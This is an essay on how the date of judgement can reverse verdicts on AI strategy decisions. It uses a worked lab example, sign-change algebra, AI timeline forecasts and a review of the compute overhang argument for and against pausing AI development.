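# How the date of judgement changes the verdict on AI strategy decisions

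## What a verdict on an AI strategy decision contains

An AI strategy decision is a choice by a company, a government or a funder that aims to change how fast artificial intelligence develops, who leads its development, or how safe its products are. Examples include a government restricting chip exports, a company holding back a model or setting up a safety team, and a foundation giving money to a laboratory in the hope of influencing it. People argue about such decisions for years afterwards, usually over a verdict, which is a claim that the decision made things better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Some verdicts depend on the date of judgement. The same decision can look harmful after two years and helpful after eight, or the reverse, even if neither judge has miscalculated.

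Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one. The companies that build frontier models are often called labs. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top human experts. Forecasters disagree about how long takeoff will last, and much of AI strategy aims to put the world in a better position before it starts.

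### The four parts

Suppose a lab with 400 engineers moves 40 of them from product work to safety work. With fewer people on the product, the lab ships its next model three months late in year one, and some customers leave for a less careful rival during the delay. In year five, the safety team catches a serious fault in a new model before release. Did the decision make AI safer?

Nobody can answer that question as it stands, because a verdict has four parts and the question specifies only the decision. The second part is a baseline, which is what would have happened without the decision. Here, it could be the same lab with all 400 engineers on products. The third is a precise outcome measure, the quantity that gets better or worse. This example uses the number of serious incidents that AI products cause, whichever company made them. The fourth is a verdict date, when someone adds up the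 decision's effects and judges them. The time between the decision and the verdict date is the horizon.

Suppose the customers who left for the rival suffer three serious incidents that they would otherwise have avoided, all in year one, and the fault would have caused twenty in year five if it had gone out. The decision has then led to three more serious incidents by the end of year two, but seventeen fewer by the end of year eight. A complete verdict would be: "Moving the 40 engineers, compared with leaving them on products, led to 17 fewer serious incidents across all AI products by the end of year eight." People leave out the last six words roughly because the sentence sounds finished without them. But it then has no definite truth value, because the full verdict would be false if it ended with "year two" instead.

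The baseline is also a problem, because the lab that kept all its engineers on products does not exist and nobody can count its incidents. Statisticians call this general difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. As Titiunik (2015) restates it, an observer sees only the outcome of the course someone took and has to rely on assumptions to infer the outcome of the alternative. Those assumptions can determine the verdict. Suppose the lab would have built a safety team anyway in year three, after an accident somewhere else, and that this later team would have caught the same fault. Then the original decision brought no benefit in year five, and at every horizon it has led to three more incidents than the alternative.

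A small change to the outcome measure can also change the verdict. If the measure counts only incidents from the lab's own products, it excludes the rival's three incidents, and the decision never looks harmful.

### Why the date goes missing

People who evaluate public programmes worry a great deal about baselines but less about dates. Michael Woolcock, a social scientist at the World Bank who studies development projects, suggests a reason in *The Importance of Time and Trajectories in Understanding Project Effectiveness*. He thinks evaluators assume by default that a project's impact grows in a straight line. If impact did grow in a straight line from zero, leaving out the date would do little damage, because the date would affect the size of the verdict but not whether it was positive or negative. Leaving it out starts to matter when the line bends far enough to cross zero.

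Woolcock's usual illustration is a garden. A red oak takes more than two years to go from flower to acorn to sapling. Someone who plants an acorn, sees nothing after six months and concludes that the planting failed is reasoning sensibly but is wrong about how oaks grow. They could have fairly judged a sunflower within weeks. Development projects also take different amounts of time to show results. A bridge is useful on the day it opens, but legal reform takes much longer. Woolcock cites a World Bank estimate that the fastest-reforming developing countries took 41 years to improve the rule of law by one standard deviation (a common statistical unit of spread between cases). An evaluator who visits after three years will accurately find very little, but would be wrong to infer that the reform does not work.

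Woolcock first argued in *Toward a plurality of methods in project evaluation* (*Journal of Development Effectiveness*, 2009) that an evaluation needs both a plausible baseline and some knowledge of the project's impact trajectory, the path its effect follows over time. *Reasons for Using Mixed Methods in the Evaluation of Complex Projects* (Woolcock, 2019) illustrates this with a diagram of four trajectories and three possible evaluation dates. At one date, the four projects happen to show about the same impact, and an evaluator would report consistent results. At another, they range from spectacular success to dismal failure. A randomised trial would not remove this problem. It assigns people to a programme by lot so that those left out can serve as the baseline, and it is the best tool for that purpose, but it doesn't show when to measure the impact. Woolcock adds that, in practice, politics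 and administration mostly determine the follow-up date, rather than science.

Political science came to a similar view. In *Politics in Time* (2004), Paul Pierson argued that social scientists distort events when they study them as snapshots, and that they should build "moving pictures" instead. Howlett and Goetz call the book a landmark in their survey of research on time in politics. It starts from a point Pierson had already made in *Big, Slow-Moving, and … Invisible* (2003), that many important social processes take a long time to unfold while much of social science concentrates on what particular actors do.

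*The Study of Policy Development* (Pierson, 2005) explains why a cause may take years to show an effect. Some causes build up gradually, like a shift in the age of a population. Others have no visible effect until they pass a threshold. Some work through a chain of events, each of which has to cause the next. And some changes have only a certain chance of happening in any given period, so several periods may pass before they happen. The work of the 40 engineers in the example probably combines several of these. They spend years building tests and tools, with little result that an outsider could see, before a particular model turns up with a particular fault.

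Pierson's cases cover the time before a decision as well as the time after it. For the time before, he draws on Doug McAdam's history of the American civil rights movement, which gives more weight to the decline of the cotton economy from the mid-1920s than to the famous events of 1954 and 1955. For the time after, he uses Eric Patashnik's work on three American reforms that observers celebrated when they passed: airline deregulation, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 and the farm subsidy reform of 1996. A scholar whose study ended at enactment would have counted all three as successes, but only airline deregulation lasted. Organised interests gradually eroded the other two.

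This evidence shows that the verdict date can matter, but not how often it does, because Pierson and Woolcock argue from chosen cases. The Center for Research Evaluation's *No straight line to change* acknowledges that evaluators do not know how to time their work better, since nobody has systematically mapped how the effects of social programmes develop.

People can also abuse the idea by asking for more time to defend any failing project. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Overcoming premature evaluation* describes the J-curve, in which a programme that will eventually succeed first dips below the line that marks success. During the dip, it looks the same as a bad programme. Evaluating much later doesn't solve the problem, because the later date is arbitrary too. USAID Learning Lab points out that nobody knows whether the change will become observable in year 18 or year 19. Woolcock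 instead asks people to state, with reasons, which results they expect and by when. A project that misses its own forecast then counts as a disappointment, even if its defenders ask for more time.

### The critical date

A slow development project can be given as long as it needs to show results, but a decision about AI may not have that long, so the lesson from development projects only partly applies.

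The critical date is the date at which the outcome that matters most is settled, for instance when AI able to cause a catastrophe arrives. Suppose that in the example such an AI arrives in year four, and that people care most about whether it arrives safely. The late shipment and the stronger rival have had their effect by then, but the team catches the fault in year five, too late to affect that outcome. If the critical date is in year six, the same decision may be one of the better ones the lab ever made. Waiting longer before judging is therefore only sometimes good advice for AI decisions, and nobody knows the critical date beforehand.

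Often the danger is spread over a period and has no single date. The useful quantity is then the hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. The sum of the monthly hazards over a period is the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe during the period is 1 − e^(−H). With a hazard of 0.1 percent a month for five years, H is 0.06 and the probability is about 5.8 percent. A decision can raise the hazard in its early months and lower it later, so whether it has made a catastrophe more or less likely depends on how many months are included, just as the count of incidents did.

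### Three reasons a verdict can change

A verdict on an old decision sometimes reverses because the decision's effects showed it to be better or worse than people had thought, but it can also reverse for reasons unrelated to those effects.

The effect itself may have changed sign, and only this case is a sign reversal in the strict sense. In the example, the total is minus three in year two and plus seventeen in year eight, because a larger, later benefit outweighs an early loss. Only the horizon differs between the two dates. The baseline, the measure and the quality of the evidence are the same.

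Real cases are often less clear-cut than the invented one. Woolcock reports on grants that helped small and medium-sized firms in Tunisia to export. At first, the exports of firms that received grants grew faster and were more varied than those of a control group, but a later study found that the gains had not lasted. That effect faded rather than reversed, and a land reform in Cambodia comes closer to a reversal. Woolcock thinks the reform was rightly hailed as an early success, but the attempt to expand it nearly brought down the administrative system that ran it. Even then, the expansion was arguably a separate decision that deserves its own verdict.

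A verdict can also change while the effect stays exactly where it was, because the evidence improves or someone revises the estimate of the baseline. Imagine that in year six the rival opens its records, and they show that the customers who left the lab had signed their new contracts before the delay. The three incidents would have happened anyway. The verdict at the two-year horizon moves from harmful to neutral, although nothing about year two has changed. Woolcock describes a survey in India whose first results put domestic violence below the level in the United States. Further interviews showed that the average Indian household would not count a slap as domestic violence. The amount of violence was what it had been all along, and the estimate had been wrong. (The survey measured how common something was and not what a decision had done, but an estimated effect can go wrong in the same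 way.)

The measure may also have changed. Woolcock imagines a jobs programme that raises wages but also raises stress and ill health. Evaluators studying the same people on the same day would call it a success if they measured wages and a failure if they measured health. This may be the easiest change to miss in arguments about AI, because people's concerns shift over the years and they seldom say that their measure has shifted too. A critic in year two says that the lab's decision was a mistake because it lost market share. A historian in year eight says that it was wise because it prevented seventeen incidents. They don't yet disagree, because they are judging the decision by different measures. If the lab still hasn't regained those customers by year eight, the critic's verdict still holds by the critic's own measure.

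An evaluator can tell a sign reversal from a change in the evidence or the measure by recalculating the effect at both the early and the late date, using one outcome measure and the best evidence and baseline estimate available today. If the two results still have opposite signs, there has been a sign reversal. If the signs match, the verdict changed because of the evidence or the measure. Many real disputes will involve both kinds of change.

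### The choice and its consequences

Everything so far concerns a decision's effects. The verdict on those effects can differ from the verdict on whether the decision was a good one, given what the people making it knew.

Suppose that when the lab moves its engineers, its managers expect the delay to cause about three incidents. They also put the chance of a serious fault in the next five years at 30 percent, expect such a fault to cause twenty incidents if it got out, and believe that the team would catch it. They therefore expect the move to prevent 0.3 × 20, or six, incidents and cause three, which makes the choice sound. But in seven cases out of ten, no fault appears and the team has nothing to catch. The verdict on the consequences then stays at minus three, and the sound choice looks bad however long anyone waits. A careless choice can likewise look good through luck.

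A longer horizon makes it harder to judge the quality of a choice from its results. Pierson argues that the long-run effects of a policy are often unintended by-products, partly because politicians attend to the near term and partly because, in a crowded and complicated society, even shrewd people cannot foresee most of what follows from their actions. He repeats Jacob Hacker's warning against the "temptation to conflate intentions with effects". People conflate them readily, especially when they already know the outcome. If the invented lab set up its safety team mainly to please a regulator, the catch in year five still counts in full towards the verdict on the consequences, but it is weak evidence of the managers' foresight.

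The judgement of a choice changes when someone learns more about what the decision-makers knew or could reasonably have found out, not merely because the horizon lengthens. For the lab, that would mean learning where the 30 percent figure came from and whether anybody in the room had argued for a different one.

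## How an effect can change sign as time passes

The invented lab's two effects each arrived all at once, one in year one and the other in year five. Real effects mostly build up gradually. A rival gains ground over months, and a safety team's tests and tools improve over years. The net effect can still change sign, and simple algebra gives the conditions and the date.

The algebra needs an outcome measure that can move smoothly. Take the chance, in percent, that the world would come through safely if AI able to cause a catastrophe arrived on a given date. Suppose that moving the 40 engineers lowers this chance at first, because a less careful rival pulls ahead, and raises it later through the safety team's work. Call the full size of the cost C and the full size of the benefit B, both in percentage points. Each effect also has a time constant, which is the time it takes to reach about 63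 percent of its full size. (After three time constants it has reached about 95 percent.) The cost has time constant c and the benefit has time constant b. After t years, the net effect of the decision is

N(t) = B(1 − e^(−t/b)) − C(1 − e^(−t/c))

Each bracket starts at zero and climbs towards one, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

### A fast cost and a slow benefit

Let B = 10, b = 8, C = 4 and c = 1. N falls to its lowest point, −1.41, about 16 months after the decision. By the end of year 2 the cost has reached 3.46 of its 4 points and the benefit 2.21 of its 10, so N is about −1.25. N is −0.67 at year 3 and reaches zero just before year 4. By year 10 it is +3.1, and over the following decades it rises slowly towards B − C = 6.

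Two conditions produce this pattern: B must be larger than C, so that the decision ends up helpful, and the cost must grow faster than the benefit at the start. The benefit initially grows at B/b points a year and the cost at C/c. Here those rates are 1.25 and 4, so N falls before it rises. The cost's growth fades sooner than the benefit's, so once the benefit is growing faster, it stays that way. N therefore never turns down again, and it crosses zero only once after the start.

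A rule that goes back to Descartes confirms the count. *Contrastive Moments* (2023), a paper on the theory of machine learning, gives a version for exponentials, in which a sum with its terms ordered by exponent has at most as many zeros as its coefficients have sign changes. Here N is (B − C) − Be^(−t/b) + Ce^(−t/c), and its signs run plus, minus, plus, so it has at most two zeros. One is at t = 0, when nothing has happened yet, which leaves one for the crossing. *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* (2019), a signal-processing paper, uses the same rule to prove that a similar curve, which starts below zero and ends above it, changes sign exactly once.

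This equation also applies to chemical plants. Abd. Hamid's lecture slides, *Process Control and Dynamics*, describe an "inverse response", in which the output of a process first moves the wrong way after someone changes an input. Two competing effects produce an inverse response when B/b < C/c, though the slides use different letters. An engineer can usually change the input again and watch what happens, but people who judge a lab's decision see only one run and can't observe the baseline.

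Whether the decision looks good early and whether it looks good late are separate questions, so there are four possible cases:

| | Cost grows faster at the start (B/b < C/c) | Benefit grows faster at the start (B/b > C/c) |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit larger in the end (B > C)** | Harmful, then helpful | Helpful at every date |
| **Cost larger in the end (C > B)** | Harmful at every date | Helpful, then harmful |

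In two of the four cases, the date of judgement changes the size of the verdict but not its sign. A decision can therefore have both harms and benefits, even ones that arrive at different speeds, without its verdict reversing.

The exponential shape is used for convenience. Some of the causes Pierson describes do nothing until they pass a threshold, and a benefit from such a cause would start later and rise more steeply. If the cost comes first and the benefit is eventually larger, N must cross zero at least once, but with other shapes it could cross more than once.

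When the crossing happens is also much less certain than whether it happens. In the example, the cost has almost reached its full size by the time the effects cancel, so the crossing comes after about b × ln(B/(B − C)), or 4.1 years. If the benefit tops out at 5 points instead of 10, the decision still becomes helpful, but only in year 13. An evaluator in year 2 would have to tell these two cases apart after seeing only about the first fifth of the benefit's growth.

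### Early successes that sour

If the cost and the benefit are swapped, so that the decision brings a quick gain of 4 points and a slow loss of 10, every value of N keeps its size and changes its sign. The decision is worth +1.25 at year 2, so someone who judged it then would have found a real success, but it is worth zero near year 4 and −3.1 at year 10.

Merchant shipping's effect on the planet's temperature is a physical example. Burning ship fuel emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphate particles that cool it by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. The particles stay in the air for days or weeks, and the carbon dioxide for more than a century. All the studies that Eyring and colleagues reviewed in *Transport impacts on atmosphere and climate* (2010) agreed that shipping's present net effect on the planet's energy balance was cooling.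 Over 50 years, though, the warming and cooling from current emissions nearly cancel out.

The shipping case also shows how hard it can be to work out when an effect changes sign. Eyring and colleagues put the 2005 effect of shipping's carbon dioxide at +37 milliwatts per square metre, give or take 25 percent. Their central estimate for the effect of ship exhaust on clouds was −409, but the estimates ranged from −47 to −737. The size of the faster effect, the one on clouds, is less certain even though it has already happened.

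*Shipping emissions* describes a shift from cooling to warming after some decades, but part of that shift comes from new rules that cut the sulphur in the exhaust. Because the rules are a separate decision with their own effect, only the part of the shift that would have happened without them is strictly a sign reversal.

### When the benefit wears off

In the formula, an effect is permanent once it arrives, but many effects don't last, like the export gains of the Tunisian firms. The benefits of safety work can also fade, because researchers leave and the tests they wrote for one generation of models may be of little use on the next.

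Suppose the benefit in the example also fades by about 5 percent a year, which means multiplying it by e^(−t/20). The decision is now harmful until some time in year 7, helpful from then until year 15, and harmful again afterwards. Its net effect peaks around year 10, at only a third of a point. Evaluators in years 2, 10 and 20 would judge the decision harmful, helpful and harmful, and all would be right. If the benefit fades twice as fast, the decision never becomes helpful. The second crossing is possible because N now has four terms with alternating signs, so under the rule of signs it can have up to three zeros, one of them at t = 0.

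Costs can also fade. If the customers who left for the rival return, the lab's decision breaks even sooner. A lasting benefit then eventually outweighs the cost, even if the benefit is smaller than the cost was at its peak.

### The effect at a date and the effect up to a date

N(t) is the difference the decision makes to the world's chances if the dangerous AI arrives in year t. Past events affect it only through the state in which they left the world. In the earlier example, by contrast, the incidents formed a running total, so the three from year one still counted in year eight.

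Climate scientists have to choose between these two ways of counting whenever they compare greenhouse gases. In a glossary, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) notes that such comparisons may differ in whether they take the outcome "for a specified point in time or integrated over a specified time horizon". "Integrated" means summed over every moment of the period. We can sum N in the same way and measure the total in point-years, much as labour is measured in working hours.

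| Year | Effect at that date (points) | Effect summed up to that date (point-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.25 | −2.24 |
| 4 | +0.01 | −3.55 |
| 6 | +1.29 | −2.22 |
| 8 | +2.32 | +1.43 |
| 10 | +3.14 | +6.92 |

The sum turns positive only after about 7.3 years, more than three years after the effect itself, because the later gains must first make up for the early losses. Two people who judge the decision in year 6 can therefore use the same formula, baseline and date and still reach opposite verdicts, if one looks at the effect at that point and the other at the sum so far.

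Whether to add up the effect over time or measure it at a single date depends on how the harm happens. If AI products cause some incidents every year, the early ones are real losses, so the sum is the fair measure. The same is true of a danger that is present every month, and some models of a pause in AI development therefore add up a monthly hazard. If a single event settles the outcome, what matters is how well prepared the world is on that day. Being less prepared for three years before the event does no harm in itself if the world has caught up by then.

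### Weighting by the critical date

When a single event settles the outcome, the relevant effect is N at the date of that event, which is −1.25 in year 2 and +3.14 in year 10. A manager who has to decide now can only weight the effect at each possible date by the probability of that date. If she puts 80 percent on year 2 and 20 percent on year 10, the expected effect is 0.8 × (−1.25) + 0.2 × 3.14, or about −0.37, and she should oppose the decision. A colleague who puts 40 percent on year 2 and 60 percent on year 10 gets about +1.38 and should support it. The expected effect is negative when the probability of year 2 is above about 72 percent. The two managers agree on the harm, the benefit, both time constants, the baseline and the measure, so further study of the safety team's work would not resolve their disagreement. They disagree only about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI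 will reach some level of ability.

These weights change as time passes. Suppose year 2 goes by and the AI has not arrived. The first manager had only one other date in mind, so all her probability moves to year 10 and her estimate jumps from −0.37 to +3.1, even though she has learned nothing new about the safety team.

Real forecasts cover many dates, but people usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the AI has a 50% chance of having arrived. This can mislead. Suppose the AI has a constant chance of arriving at any moment, with an average wait of m years. The expected effect of the decision is then Bm/(m + b) − Cm/(m + c), which in the example is zero when m is about 3.7 years. The median wait is then only 2.5 years, and at that date the decision is worth about −1, but larger gains at late dates offset the losses at early ones. A forecaster with a short median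 and a long tail of later dates may therefore have good reason to support slow work.

Funders face a similar timing problem, since money they hold back earns interest but doesn't help if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before they spend it. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool to find the best spending schedule. They tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated the actual rate at 3 percent at most.

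This all assumes that the decision doesn't move the critical date. A decision that slows or speeds up AI changes the probabilities as well as the effects, and may exchange time now for time later.

### How far apart the forecasts are

In 2026, published timelines differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is near the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction), is at the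 late end. Its median date for AGI was 2050 in a survey taken in April and May, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts.

Other forecasts fall in between. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

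Forecast dates vary partly because forecasters define AGI differently. The LEAP panel's definition requires a system to beat experts in the top tenth at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Mowshowitz lists several other events that people may have in mind, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This point is probably the closest to a critical date, and it need not fall in the same year as any milestone that forecasters name.

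The evidence is also thin in places. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because of a November report by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly thanks to AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, so few outsiders can check the estimate. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress is slower, because data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the fast forecasts imply. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed data, so he and METR largely describe different companies.

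Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most, including his own, had been too slow, and that superforecasters were among the furthest off. This is a reason to give 2050 somewhat less weight as a date for AGI, though predicting the next 18 months is easier than predicting when AGI will arrive.

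Forecasters also change their minds quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report.

Suppose a lab takes the decision in the example at the end of 2026, and each forecast is crudely reduced to a single critical date at the end of the year named. The decision is then worth −1.35 if the date is 2027, −1.25 if 2028, −0.67 if 2029 and +5.5 if 2050. Lifland's revision alone would take it from about break-even to harmful, but this would not be a sign reversal, because the change would be in the evidence.

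## The compute overhang argument and the evidence for it

A decision to slow down or speed up AI, unlike the hypothetical lab's decision, moves the critical date and may also change how fast AI improves in the months before that date. A government that limits the training of new models might gain several calm years and then face a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

A compute overhang is compute that is available but unused for frontier training, so capabilities could jump once a limit on that training ends. A limit that creates a large overhang could look helpful in its third year and harmful in its sixth. Someone who pushed AI forward in the same years could look reckless at first and prudent later.

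### The argument step by step

The argument assumes that a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the product of the money a company spends on a training run, the number of computing operations each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, or how much capability each operation yields. A company that doubles its budget while chips get twice as cheap and algorithms twice as efficient has eight times the effective compute.

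Suppose governments ban for five years any training run larger than the largest so far. Chips and algorithms would still improve, because chip makers would have other customers and researchers could look for better algorithms in small experiments. When the ban ended, a lab could use five years of improvements in a single training run, and its next model might be far better than its last.

The size of the jump depends partly on how quickly computing power gets cheaper. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, used an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy four times as much after five years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold every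 year. Cheaper chips alone would therefore let a lab with an unchanged budget make up no more than one ordinary year of growth. For a large overhang, the number of chips or the budgets would have to keep growing during the ban, or the algorithms would have to keep improving.

The argument also depends on sudden improvement being more dangerous than gradual improvement. Belrose thinks it is more dangerous because alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, rely on feedback. They watch how a system behaves, correct it and watch again. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, they can use systems they have already tested to help with the next one. After a sudden jump in capability, they might have few chances to correct problems before AI became dangerous. Governments and the public would also have less time to adapt.

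If all this is right, progress now uses up compute as it arrives and leaves less for a jump later. But this is a reason to speed up only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* acknowledges that even if a slow takeoff is safer, and more likely if AI arrives soon, this path may not be the safest overall. Speeding up might sacrifice years before takeoff that are worth more than the months it adds during takeoff.

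### Two meanings of overhang

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether takeoff would be fast or slow. If plenty of hardware already exists when someone finds the right software, the first human-level AI could run in many copies almost at once. Such an overhang could build up even without a ban, because researchers took a long time to find the right idea.

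OpenAI made the idea part of a strategy. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it called for a gradual transition to AGI, in which it would release one system after another so that people could adjust to each. According to a passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They expected short timelines to make coordination easier and to make takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang". But OpenAI also thought that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments, and that the leading ones might at some point agree to limit the growth of training compute.

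Readers of the LessWrong discussion found the phrase about overhang confusing because it could mean two nearly opposite things. The first is spending headroom, which is how much further companies could raise the compute in their largest runs. If AGI comes soon, companies won't have reached their limits, so the headroom will be large. The second is stockpiled compute, which is how much more compute exists than an AGI needs. One reader explained OpenAI's claim by imagining ten years with no work on AGI, after which chips might be so good that an AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. If AGI comes soon, it will probably need a large share of the world's best machines, so the stockpile will be small.

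Suppose the first AGI takes a $2 billion training run that uses a tenth of the world's AI chips, and the richest company would be willing to pay $100 billion. The spending headroom is then fiftyfold, but the existing stockpile of chips allows only a tenfold increase in compute until more are built. OpenAI's claim makes sense for the stockpile but is backwards for the spending headroom, because short timelines leave more room for a jump in spending.

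### Before or after spending peaks

Whether early progress softens takeoff depends on how much compute dangerous AI requires. Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, divides the future into two phases. In the "ramp-up" phase, training compute grows because companies spend more and chips improve. In the "ramped up" phase, the leading company is spending as much as it is willing to, so its compute grows only as chips get cheaper and, more slowly, as the world economy grows.

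Early acceleration may help if transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives after spending has peaked. By then, companies will have used up the growth that can happen quickly, so they will approach the dangerous level at the pace of the chip industry. If transformative AI arrives while spending is still ramping up, companies will have ample room to spend more, whether or not someone hurried them along, so acceleration mainly brings its arrival forward.

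In a small model that Maxime Riché built in 2023, acceleration has an even worse result when timelines are short. Takeoff in this model starts when the product of spending, hardware and algorithms reaches a fixed threshold. If more of that product comes from spending, less has to come from algorithms, so more algorithmic improvements are left for AI researchers to find quickly once takeoff begins. Tripling the speed at which companies used up their spending headroom raised the peak speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year.

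A second effect made the difference much larger. The machines that train a model can run copies of it afterwards, so a larger training budget means more automated researchers on the first day of takeoff. Riché assumed that a budget 100 times as large would allow 10 times as many copies. With this effect included, the same tripling raised the peak speed from 24 to 52. Riché warned that only the relative changes are meaningful and that the model might be wrong in important ways. One reader objected that the model treats the room to increase spending as fixed, whereas it grows as the world builds more AI chips. Spending early leaves less time for that growth, a benefit of acceleration that the model omits.

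Acceleration looks slightly better in the model when timelines are long. Spending reaches its maximum before takeoff with or without acceleration, so accelerating doesn't change the speed of takeoff. It only gives researchers more years to study capable models.

Whitfill and colleagues used press reports of OpenAI's projections, in which the company's compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and then grows more slowly. If other labs follow a similar path, Lifland's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 falls during the ramp-up in spending, while the LEAP panel's forecast of 2050 falls long after it. Someone who agrees with Lifland has little reason to think that progress in 2026 will make takeoff slower.

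A forecast that puts the critical date as late as 2050 doesn't support the overhang argument either, at least against a short limit imposed now. If a five-year limit ended in 2031 and labs had caught up by 2033, the jump would be over long before 2050. An overhang is most dangerous when the limit ends close to the critical date, because the catch-up then carries AI through the dangerous levels of capability.

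Gloor concludes that governments should restrict training compute almost as soon as possible. Anyone who disagrees has to believe either that transformative AI is out of reach during the ramp-up, or that the gains in worlds where it comes later outweigh the losses in worlds where it comes sooner. He thinks the first belief takes too much confidence. He doubts the second because a premature slowdown might still turn out fine, but the mistake of slowing down too late can't be undone.

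Gloor also answers people who would rather save a slowdown for "crunch time", the period just before dangerous AI, when alignment research will be most useful. Algorithms would keep improving even under a perfect limit on compute, so crunch time couldn't last indefinitely. Anyone who wants more time in that period has to start slowing down somewhat earlier. In May 2023, Gloor thought crunch time might already have begun.

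### A year now for half a year later

In 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the whole timeline forward by only about half a year. Some processes, such as building chips, training people, developing products and raising investment, take time regardless, and impressive AI speeds them up by less than a year.

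In a hypothetical case, an intermediate level of AI arrives in year 4 and dangerous AI in year 10 without any push, and in years 3 and 9.5 with one. The push removes a year of preparation before the intermediate level but lengthens the time between the two levels from 6 years to 6.5. The gain equals the loss if a year in the later period is worth twice as much as a year in the earlier one.

More generally, if each year lost now yields r later years, and each later year is worth v times as much as a year now, the net gain per lost year is rv − 1, measured in years at today's value. The trade is worthwhile when v is greater than 1/r.

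| Time returned for each year lost | Later year worth 1.5 times as much | Later year worth 2 times as much | Later year worth 4 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 months | −0.63 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 months | −0.25 | 0 | +1 |
| 9 months | +0.13 | +0.5 | +2 |

The date of judgement matters because the loss comes before the gain. If the trade gives up one early year and returns half a year later, when each year is worth four times as much, its final net value is +1, measured in early years. But its net value is −1 until the extra time begins, and reaches zero only three months into that time.

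Both numbers are guesses, and Christiano presented the half-year as an illustration of a plausible view. If progress were exponential, at a rate nobody could change, a one-year push would bring every later milestone a year closer and return nothing. A researcher who replied to Christiano described preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies in which a large advance had no apparent effect on the later rate of progress. That would also put the return near zero, but the dataset was small and the researcher hadn't run rigorous statistics.

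Christiano thought that faster AI progress had been good on balance until around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and bad since then. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached its 2023 level of AI by 2018. Further scaling would then have been slower because researchers would already have found the easy improvements, so people would have had longer to respond to the danger.

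He thought it fairly likely that he would later call his verdict on 2023 wrong. Good safety work might turn out to have started only once researchers had systems in which they could study the real risks. In that case, safety work in 2023 would have mattered so much less than time near the end that faster progress in 2023 was beneficial after all. He added that if catastrophically risky AI was very close, progress in 2023 could be significantly harmful.

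The effect itself would have changed sign if the world first lost a year of useful preparation and later gained time that was worth more. But Christiano was already weighing both the loss and the gain in 2023, so if he changes his overall verdict, it will be because he has new evidence about v, the relative value of later time.

Critics of his view disputed the baseline, putting the turning point earlier, at GPT-2 or a similar event. They denied that the field would have ended up with large general-purpose language models anyway. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn so much attention to scale, researchers might have pursued safer kinds of AI. In that case, faster progress changed the kind of AI that researchers built, and weighing years now against years later leaves out much of the harm.

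### Would labs catch up?

A limit produces rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly (or labs find a way around it) and labs then return to roughly where they would have been without it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, treats these as separate questions. After a two-year pause, labs might return to the old trend, or they might resume at the old rate from where they stopped and stay two years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the result would be somewhere in between.

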